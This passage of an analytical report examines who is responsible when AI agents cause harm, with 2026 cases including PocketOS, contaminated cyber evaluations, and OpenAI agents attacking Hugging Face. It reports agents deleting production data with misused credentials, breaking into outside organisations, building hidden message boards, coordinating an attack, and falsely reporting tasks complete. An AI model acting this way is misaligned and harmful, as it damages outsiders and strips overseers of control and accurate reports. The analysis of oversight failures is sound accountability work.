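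"User error" is also an odd name for the problem unless the engineer set those permissions, which Amazon doesn't claim. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This organisational change suggests that the engineer was not the whole explanation.

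Nobody at PocketOS, a car-rental software firm, knew that one of its stored tokens could delete a volume, according to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane writes that he had created the token to add and remove web domains, and that the firm would never have stored it had they known what else it could do. On 24 April 2026, an agent working in a practice environment ran into mismatched credentials, found the token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume, erasing the firm's database.

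Crane claimed that Railway, the infrastructure provider, offered no way to limit what a token could access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that the token in this case covered the whole account. Railway seems to be right that these limits existed, but Crane's complaint still partly holds. Apart from a log-in scheme for outside apps, nothing on Abdelwahab's list would let a customer create a token that can only change domains. Abdelwahab also concedes that the set-up process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest route gave a token more access than the work required. The Daily WTF reasonably asks why PocketOS was keeping the token in its code.

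Even someone who knew Railway's product well could have misjudged the danger. A person who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program requested the same deletion, it took effect at once. Railway has since given both the same delay.

Crane believed that the backups had gone with the volume, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deleted them. He restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway, which ran the infrastructure, still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. It kept separate off-site copies in case of disasters, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's post of 27 April saying that his data was back. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable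 in Railway's own interface.

While PocketOS was running on the old copy, its newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) argues that the blast radius should include the payments, orders and messages that follow from a wrong action, as well as the systems the agent touched. By that standard, the cost of restoring a database understates the damage.

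### When a contractor builds the boundary

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a fictional company's network and retrieving a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several AI developers, had provided the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that there was no internet access, but neither firm knew that the environments were connected to the internet.

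In the incident Anthropic considers the most serious of the three, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that had no part in the exercise but downloads new packages from the registry to scan them, so no list of systems on the test network would have included it. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

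The count of three was too low. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that its first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Although Anthropic was already looking for this problem, it did not learn until August that more of its tests had been connected to the internet.

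The companies gave different accounts of who was at fault. Anthropic described a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", listed precautions that both could have taken, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into another company during a test that involved Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model changed that company's internal systems. Meta attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In a letter, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment and monitoring, and how the company authorises tests with weaker safety guardrails.

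In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular admits that internet access was "unintentionally made available" and that its staff failed to notice that the fictional name matched a real domain. It promises to agree more clearly with customers on how each exercise is set up. The post says that the public disclosures all stem from a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its three incidents involved three different scenarios. The post names no customers, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that it doesn't give the total number of incidents either.

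Knowing what opened the connection doesn't settle who was responsible, though Meta may well be right about the cause. Irregular was in the best position to know how it had set up the network. Its customers chose it and supplied the models. Anthropic ran its models without the safeguards on its public products, which it says is safe only if the environment is properly contained. It also says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped expose the problem. Checking every route out of a complicated test network takes some work, but testing whether one machine can load an outside web page takes seconds. Irregular and the developers should both have known that the models could reach the internet, so neither can use ignorance as an excuse under the knowledge condition for blame.

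Trial runs would probably not have warned the operators. Irregular says the problem occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first count works out to about one in 23,500 runs. At that rate, a deployer who tried an agent a hundred times would have a 99.6% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Anthropic has also changed its view of the models' part in the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Its later assessment says the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. Researchers edited what Mythos 5 saw and re-ran it from points in the transcript, and it stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. In a simulated version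 of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, though Anthropic is unsure how well these figures apply to real systems.

An operational failure suggests that whoever set up the network is to blame, while a reckless model suggests that the company that trained it is. The misconfiguration put real companies within the model's reach, and the model's training affected how likely it was to attack them. Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened if the environments had been sealed.

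### A connection that the operator knew about

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute wanted to let agents download tools and to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

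AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities it had created to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to approve the change. A human reviewer caught the code and rejected it. On 28 July 2026 AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff shut everything down within about an hour. They have found no resulting harm, but they say that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

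AISI knew that the connection existed but hadn't foreseen that agents would use it on people. A maintainer who can approve code belongs on the graph as much as a server does, with an arrow to everyone who installs the project. Agents can also add arrows. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had made, and later agents found and used them.

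The institute puts part of the blame on its own choices. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also suggested that the challenge had no solution within the rules, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. The responsibility gap here is small because one organisation opened the connection, knew it was open and controlled the test.

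Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the misconfiguration in its own tests with AISI's deliberate decision. The contrast is accurate, but Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in both settings, so the state of the network can't fully explain the attacks.

### Who can reach the agent

An operator can know every system an agent can reach and still be wrong about who can use the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI assistant. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and storage, took part in a group chat, and handled e-mail. The agents could run commands without restriction and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes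 as attackers.

The study defines an agent's owner as the person who configures it and can change or revoke its permissions, so the owner is roughly both deployer and operator. Non-owners can talk to the agent but have no authority over it. The agents often failed to respect this difference. Across eleven case studies, Shapira and colleagues document agents that followed non-owners' instructions, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to people posing as the owner. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and in some cases an outsider gained partial control of a system.

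So anyone who can send an agent a message may in practice be able to use the permissions its owner gave it. If the records company's agent also read e-mail from the clinics, a receptionist at any of the forty might have been able to get it to work on the other clinics' records. No review of the company's tokens would have shown this.

Several agents also told their owners that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. One disabled its entire e-mail program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. An owner who relied on such reports would have misjudged what was still exposed.

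None of this shows how often such failures happen, because the participants were trying to break agents with unusually broad powers, and one example was enough to demonstrate a weakness. Shapira and colleagues also describe failed attacks, including one in which an agent refused to help forge e-mail. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the scheduling functions often didn't work, so the study provides little evidence about long unsupervised runs.

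However, it gave the agents access to less than many private users do. Each agent had a separate machine, and its owner could choose which outside services to connect. On a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default access all the files, credentials and services there.

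## What happens to human approval when agents act faster than people can check?

In the records case, a manager had switched off the step requiring a person to approve the agent's commands. If he had left it on, the programmer could have read the deletion command before it ran, and the patient might still have her surgery date. But a coding agent can ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, and someone who has just approved sixty harmless commands may well approve the next one without reading it. The log will then show that a person approved the deletion, even though nobody understood it.

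### Authority without understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, try to say exactly what goes wrong. They have in mind a software company where agents write changes to the code, automated tests run on each change, and a person signs it off before it goes live. The signature is supposed to combine two things. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises their formal right to trigger it, whether or not they understand it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what the decision changes and how it could plausibly fail, well enough to warrant responsibility for it. For a decision *D*, a responsibility vacuum exists when

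Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

In words, *D* has happened, and no person or body *E* had both authority over *D* and the capacity to understand it.

Whether reviewers can keep up depends on two rates. *G* is the number of decisions agents produce per day that need a person's approval. *H* is verification capacity, the number a person can examine and understand in a day. As long as *G* does not exceed *H*, reviewers can look at everything. Once *G* exceeds *τH*, the time per decision drops below the minimum anyone needs to understand it. The threshold *τ* varies with the difficulty of the decisions, the reviewers' expertise and their tools. Romanchuk and Bondar think review then stops working altogether as a way of deciding and becomes a ritual. The reviewer sees that the tests have passed and signs without reading the code, but the company's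 records look the same as if she had read it.

The argument assumes that a person must approve each decision individually, nobody is responsible for the batch as a whole, and the company rewards speed over careful checking. It covers only decisions that are irreversible or could do serious damage if wrong, such as payments and releases to live systems.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and contains no measurements. Its code samples are illustrations. Romanchuk and Bondar say the claim holds for any value of *τ*, so nobody needs to measure it.

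### 400 changes and one reviewer

Suppose the records company's agents make 400 changes a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes. A reviewer who works eight hours without a break can check 32 of them. If she has to sign all 400 the same day, she has 72 seconds for each, or 8% of the time she needs. Reviewing each one properly would leave 368 unchecked every day. After five days, the backlog would be 1,840 changes, which would take her more than 57 working days to clear even if the agents stopped.

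These numbers show that she can't do the job, but not that review collapses at some threshold. Instead of dividing her time evenly, she could read 32 changes carefully and approve the rest unread, and the vacuum would then cover 92% of the changes rather than all of them. If she could tell which 32 were the most dangerous, the others might hardly matter, which is the reasoning behind matching approval to the level of risk. Romanchuk and Bondar assert a sudden break, but their derivation doesn't rule out a gradual decline.

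The company could also hire more people. Thirteen reviewers could handle 400 changes a day. A company can overload any fixed number of reviewers if it lets output rise far enough, but Romanchuk and Bondar accept that it has a choice, and they offer three options. It can limit the agents' output to what people can verify, make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, or let automated systems decide and have the organisation answer for the results.

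The definition is also slightly circular. Capacity means understanding a decision well enough to warrant responsibility for it, so a reviewer without capacity lacks, by definition, the kind of responsibility the paper is about. This leaves out the manager who planned for 400 changes a day and one reviewer. He had authority over that plan and could have seen what was wrong with it by dividing 400 by 32. If negligence in setting up a system is enough for blame, he is to blame for whatever harm the plan lets through, even if there is a vacuum for each of the 368 changes.

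Romanchuk and Bondar claim that more automated checks can widen the gap. After a bad release, most companies add tests. Reading a test result takes much less time than reading code, so a hurried reviewer relies on the results and reads less code as tests are added. Over the months, reviewers also get out of the habit of reading code, which lowers *H* even if nobody leaves. They cite older research on over-reliance on automation, but have no data showing this effect in code review.

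Even if they are right, the claim is about how well people understand the changes, not how much harm the changes do. A new test that stops half the dangerous changes will halve the harm from them, even if the reviewer never opens another file. Most patients would presumably accept that trade, but if something does go wrong, fewer people at the company will be able to explain it to them.

### A company that doubled its output

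*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before someone merges them. The company roughly met this goal in the tenth month.

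| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If the shares in the table apply to the same period as the totals, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, not much faster than the number of reviewers. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

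This is roughly what would happen if each person could verify only a fixed amount. The evidence is indirect, though, because a reviewer may read carefully and have no comments, and the logs don't record how long anyone looked. The earlier column also shows that people were already approving half of all pull requests without comment when AI tools wrote few of them. So the well-functioning state that Romanchuk and Bondar's model starts from, in which reviewers understand everything they sign, may never have existed at this company.

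He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down by six percentage points. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, became a slightly smaller share of the total. Romanchuk and Bondar predict that reviewers will stop understanding what they approve, not that the code will get worse. Their model has no term for quality, so flat revert rates can't refute it, nor do they show that the missing human review contributed little. They do count against the more common fear that unread changes will quickly wreck the product, and He and colleagues claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

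Even on that point the evidence is fairly weak. The share of changes that were reverted fell slightly, but there were three times as many changes, so the total number of reverts rose considerably. A fault can be undone only after someone notices it, and staff who read less code may notice fewer faults. He and his colleagues acknowledge that revert and merge rates don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. The merge rate could also stay high because reviewers had become lenient. None of these measures would reveal a risk like the records company's one-in-500 chance each year of losing everything, because the rates would look normal until the loss happened.

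The study compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the mandate, those labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. So reviewers were paying attention to some of this work rather than rubber-stamping all of it, and a backlog was building. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which is close to letting the automated system decide.

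The evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 of them and reports that humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate was typically about eight points lower for pull requests with AI use, but the difference disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor. Among people operating whole fleets of agents, the rate was already only about 50% at the start of 2024, before such tools were in use, and later fell below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%.

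*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little stake in the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. But fast approval is weak evidence of careless review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than human ones on average, yet those from four of the five agents drew more comments. The study suggests that the merges may be faster because agents' changes are narrower and easier to assess.

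### Approving 97 prompts in 100

Code review at least gives people minutes or hours to check what an agent did. Permission prompts interrupt them during other work, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue." Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and people should approve them.

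In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check had let through. Adding human review to the automated check would therefore have raised the total blocked to 943, or 89.6%, a gain of about half a percentage point.

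Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Romanchuk and Bondar would expect a decline like this, but the low initial rate is a problem for their account. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so the number of prompts can't be the whole explanation.

Part of it may be what people are asked to approve. When the agent presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. A developer can easily tell whether a plan is what she wanted, but it's much harder to tell from a single command whether the volume in it is live. People also reject plans because they'd prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But it suggests that *H* depends on the kind of decisions people are given as well as how many they get, and a company can change the kind without hiring anyone.

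Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results helped it justify a change it wanted to make. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than the owner of a live database would be. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful.

Anthropic also looked at sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a model did the grading and people who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't.

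Many users had already given up on approving each command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans, which moves some control from the user to the developer. With manual approval, the programmer in the records case would have decided whether the deletion ran. In auto mode, the developer designs the check and decides what it should block, and the programmer might never see the command. In the experiment, about one dangerous command in nine got past the check. If such a command destroys a customer's data, the developer bears more of the responsibility than under manual approval, and the user bears less.

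Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That's sensible, but the company's own experiment gives little reason to expect reviewers to catch many problems if the important request looks like all the others.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, testified before a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 30 September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). He warned that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, though METR works with the companies he was describing.

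If AI systems do the monitoring, people can still usefully check the monitor. Testing it on a thousand known dangerous commands takes a few days at most and shows far more about what will get through than a thousand hurried approvals would. Whoever tests it can understand what they are signing, because they are approving one system rather than 400 separate changes.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while this person absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors,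 the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the automation helped make those mistakes likely.

The reviewer with 72 seconds per change is in a similar position. Romanchuk and Bondar describe what an investigation would find if one of her approvals caused harm. She had relied on passing tests, but those tests depended on the agent's own report that it had finished the work. The software coordinating the agents had confirmed only that the agent made this report. Every part had worked as designed, and the reviewer was the only person named on the approval.

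She may be partly to blame, because her colleagues take a signature to mean that somebody has read the change, and she knew she hadn't. How much this counts against her depends on whether the company recognised her authority to hold changes back. She deserves some of the blame if she could have stopped the queue but said nothing. If she would have lost her job for signing only 32 changes a day, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the quota.

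The idea can also serve as an excuse. Someone who gets four changes a day, has plenty of time and approves them all unread is careless. Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command early in a session fall somewhere in between. The number of prompts hadn't yet worn them down, but if five people in six make the same mistake, the design of the prompt is probably more to blame than they are.

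### Knight Capital

The best precedent is a 2012 trading failure that involved no AI. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August its automated order system malfunctioned and sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

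Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was full, but Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 and never retested what was left. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the old code kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders were full. This led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Some other investors got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones.

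Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of them 97 e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. The e-mails named the old code in an error message, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a very large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but the firm hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which reactivated the old code there too. Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect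 a faulty system from the market.

No reviewer could have approved 1,500 trades a second, and the SEC didn't suggest that anyone should have. Its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct market access to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, including automatic limits that block erroneous orders and orders above a set amount of capital. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule made the broker answerable for the system as a whole, whether or not anyone had understood a particular trade.

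The speed of trading didn't excuse Knight either. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes the SEC's co-director of enforcement, who treated the fast pace of trading as a reason to hold brokers to high standards. The SEC's order doesn't name the technician whose slip set off the failure, and who could easily have ended up in a moral crumple zone. It faults Knight for not requiring a second person to check such work. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5.

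The Knight case is evidence against a simple reading of Romanchuk and Bondar's claim about automated checks. Knight had plenty of automated signals, and 97 more e-mails wouldn't have helped. A check that only gives a busy person something else to read may well leave them understanding less. But Knight lacked automatic limits, and a check that blocks an action works whether or not anyone is paying attention.

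The Knight case also shows that people sign things they haven't understood even when they have plenty of time. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate without noticing that it said only that the firm had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed a report to him with a similar mistake. The certificate was one document a year, so *G* was about as low as it can be.

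The rule ensured that somebody would answer for the loss, but didn't prevent the loss. Knight had been in breach for more than a year by then. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders too.

The SEC's task was also easier than it would be with most agents. Knight owned the servers, employed the technician and ran the software, and a rule already made the broker responsible for controls. When an agent built by one company uses a second company's credentials to damage a third company's systems, an investigator first has to work out which company should have limited the agent.

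## Who knew, and who could have stopped it, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody has to work out which company should have limited these agents. OpenAI trained the models, ran the test environment, set the tasks and employed the people whose job was to watch, so it was developer, deployer, operator and user all at once. The tasks came from ExploitGym, a public test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Its maintainers had no part in running it at OpenAI, according to a Hugging Face timeline that Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes. (Hugging Face itself wasn't quite a third party. OpenAI was one of its customers, so the two companies presumably had a contract, though hardly one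 that anticipated this.)

Because one company filled every role, the remaining questions are who inside it knew what the agents were doing and whether those people could have stopped them. OpenAI staff noticed something wrong three times before the break-in. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, and times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew at the time |
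|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving messages for one another | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet against the rules | An internal team, around this date |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders and on-call staff |
| 4–5 July | An internal service fails, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | Responders and the leaders of incident response, though the leaders don't know about the messages |
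| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | The same people |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI learns of an attack by someone |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raises another alert | Responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | Responders, then executives |

### What a team saw in May

The agents began leaving messages when they couldn't complete their tasks. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note in an internal store of software packages asking any agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation, but they all had access to the same store. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and were leaving their own. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet from tests that were supposed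 to be offline.

Around that date an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and saw instances of internet access that OpenAI had disallowed. So some people at the company had the essential facts more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI doesn't name the team, and hasn't disclosed whom the team told or whether it had the power to halt a training run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the report, concedes that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. Perhaps the team couldn't stop the runs, or perhaps it could but saw no need. Either way, the people who later had to decide what to do about the agents didn't know what the team had seen.

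Acting in May might also have changed the model itself. The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It was in training while the message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later found that agents in training had sometimes earned rewards after probing parts of the system they had no legitimate reason to access, and that this probing became more common during one training run. The agents that set up a new message board in July were running on a model from that period. OpenAI thinks the training may have encouraged such behaviour, but does not claim to know by how much.

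### The alert of 27 June

A month later a security tool detected suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using the package store as a message board and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

This is the only point before the break-in when someone had both information and something close to authority. They looked into the matter, understood a fair amount of it and judged it tolerable, so this doesn't look like a responsibility vacuum in Romanchuk and Bondar's sense. If that judgement was wrong, it was an ordinary error of the kind that people in security teams make and answer for.

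The on-call staff didn't have all the facts, though. Agents had gained administrator control of the package store the day before, but responders didn't discover this until 5 July. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone on duty knew about the internal team's observations in May. ExploitGym agents are also supposed to attack things, so alarming activity from one may have looked like a normal part of the test. The word "advised" also leaves it unclear whether these people could have stopped the run themselves or were advising someone else, who then did nothing.

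Stopping that run wouldn't have prevented the break-in by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs. But someone would then have had to look at the message board and decide when it was safe to start again.

### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July the agents used the package store so heavily that it went down. The next day responders found a user account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with other evidence that agents had taken over the store. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they fixed the weaknesses they had found and put a rebuilt version into service. They also reported one flaw to the company that makes the software. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

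The people in charge of this response had the authority to intervene, since they shut down a service that much of OpenAI's research relied on, but they lacked knowledge. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it nearly six weeks earlier, so somebody could have told the leaders about it.

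Gaps in their knowledge probably affected what they fixed. They treated the problem as a break-in to one service and rebuilt that service, which also wiped the message board as a side effect. If they had known that agents in separate tests were pooling what they learned, they might have asked whether the agents would find another way out. Agents were on the internet again at six minutes past midnight on 8 July, about a day after the restart at most, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

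The decision to restart was probably the most important one in the sequence, because the runs that attacked Hugging Face started after it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed who made it. In its plan for avoiding a repeat, the company promises to clarify "decision rights", meaning the recognised authority to make particular decisions, such as pausing an activity or approving its restoration. That promise suggests it may well have been unclear on 7 July who was entitled to refuse the restart.

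### 1,200 agents and no observers

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 found the new message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

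Reading 70,000 messages at one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take a person 24 working days. No operator could have followed the conversation as it happened, but the existence of the board was reason enough to halt the evaluation, and staff had known of such a board since May.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks caused most of the trouble, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198. The agents had found ways to produce answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.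 Most of the agents already had an answer it would have accepted, and the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had a record of all this as it happened, because the models generate text as they reason through a task. OpenAI has since published extracts. In one, an agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another waited to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, then treated the post as permission. No one at OpenAI had given that permission. Some agents called the attack unethical and declined to join, but over 90% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues charted on the board during the attack quickly took part.

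OpenAI had automated monitors that scan this kind of text for trouble. It used them on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The information was therefore in the company's records, but no one there had seen it. People there could have ended the attack at any time that weekend if they had known about it. Activity dropped on 12 July partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the agents coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended at once.

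### What Hugging Face could see

Data first leaked from one of Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July. Within 13 hours of first running code there, the agents had expanded their access from one machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to skybrian's extract from *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That averages one action every 22 seconds for more than four days.

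Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, with the help of AI models that sort through its security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse the attacker's logs with commercial models, safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company ran an openly available model on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents and reports that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. By then the company had informed the police, but it didn't know whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

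For those few days, Hugging Face knew about the attack and could clear the agents off its own machines, but it couldn't switch them off. OpenAI could have done so but didn't know they had attacked anyone. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that a weekend attack had exposed a delay in its alerting.

### How OpenAI found out

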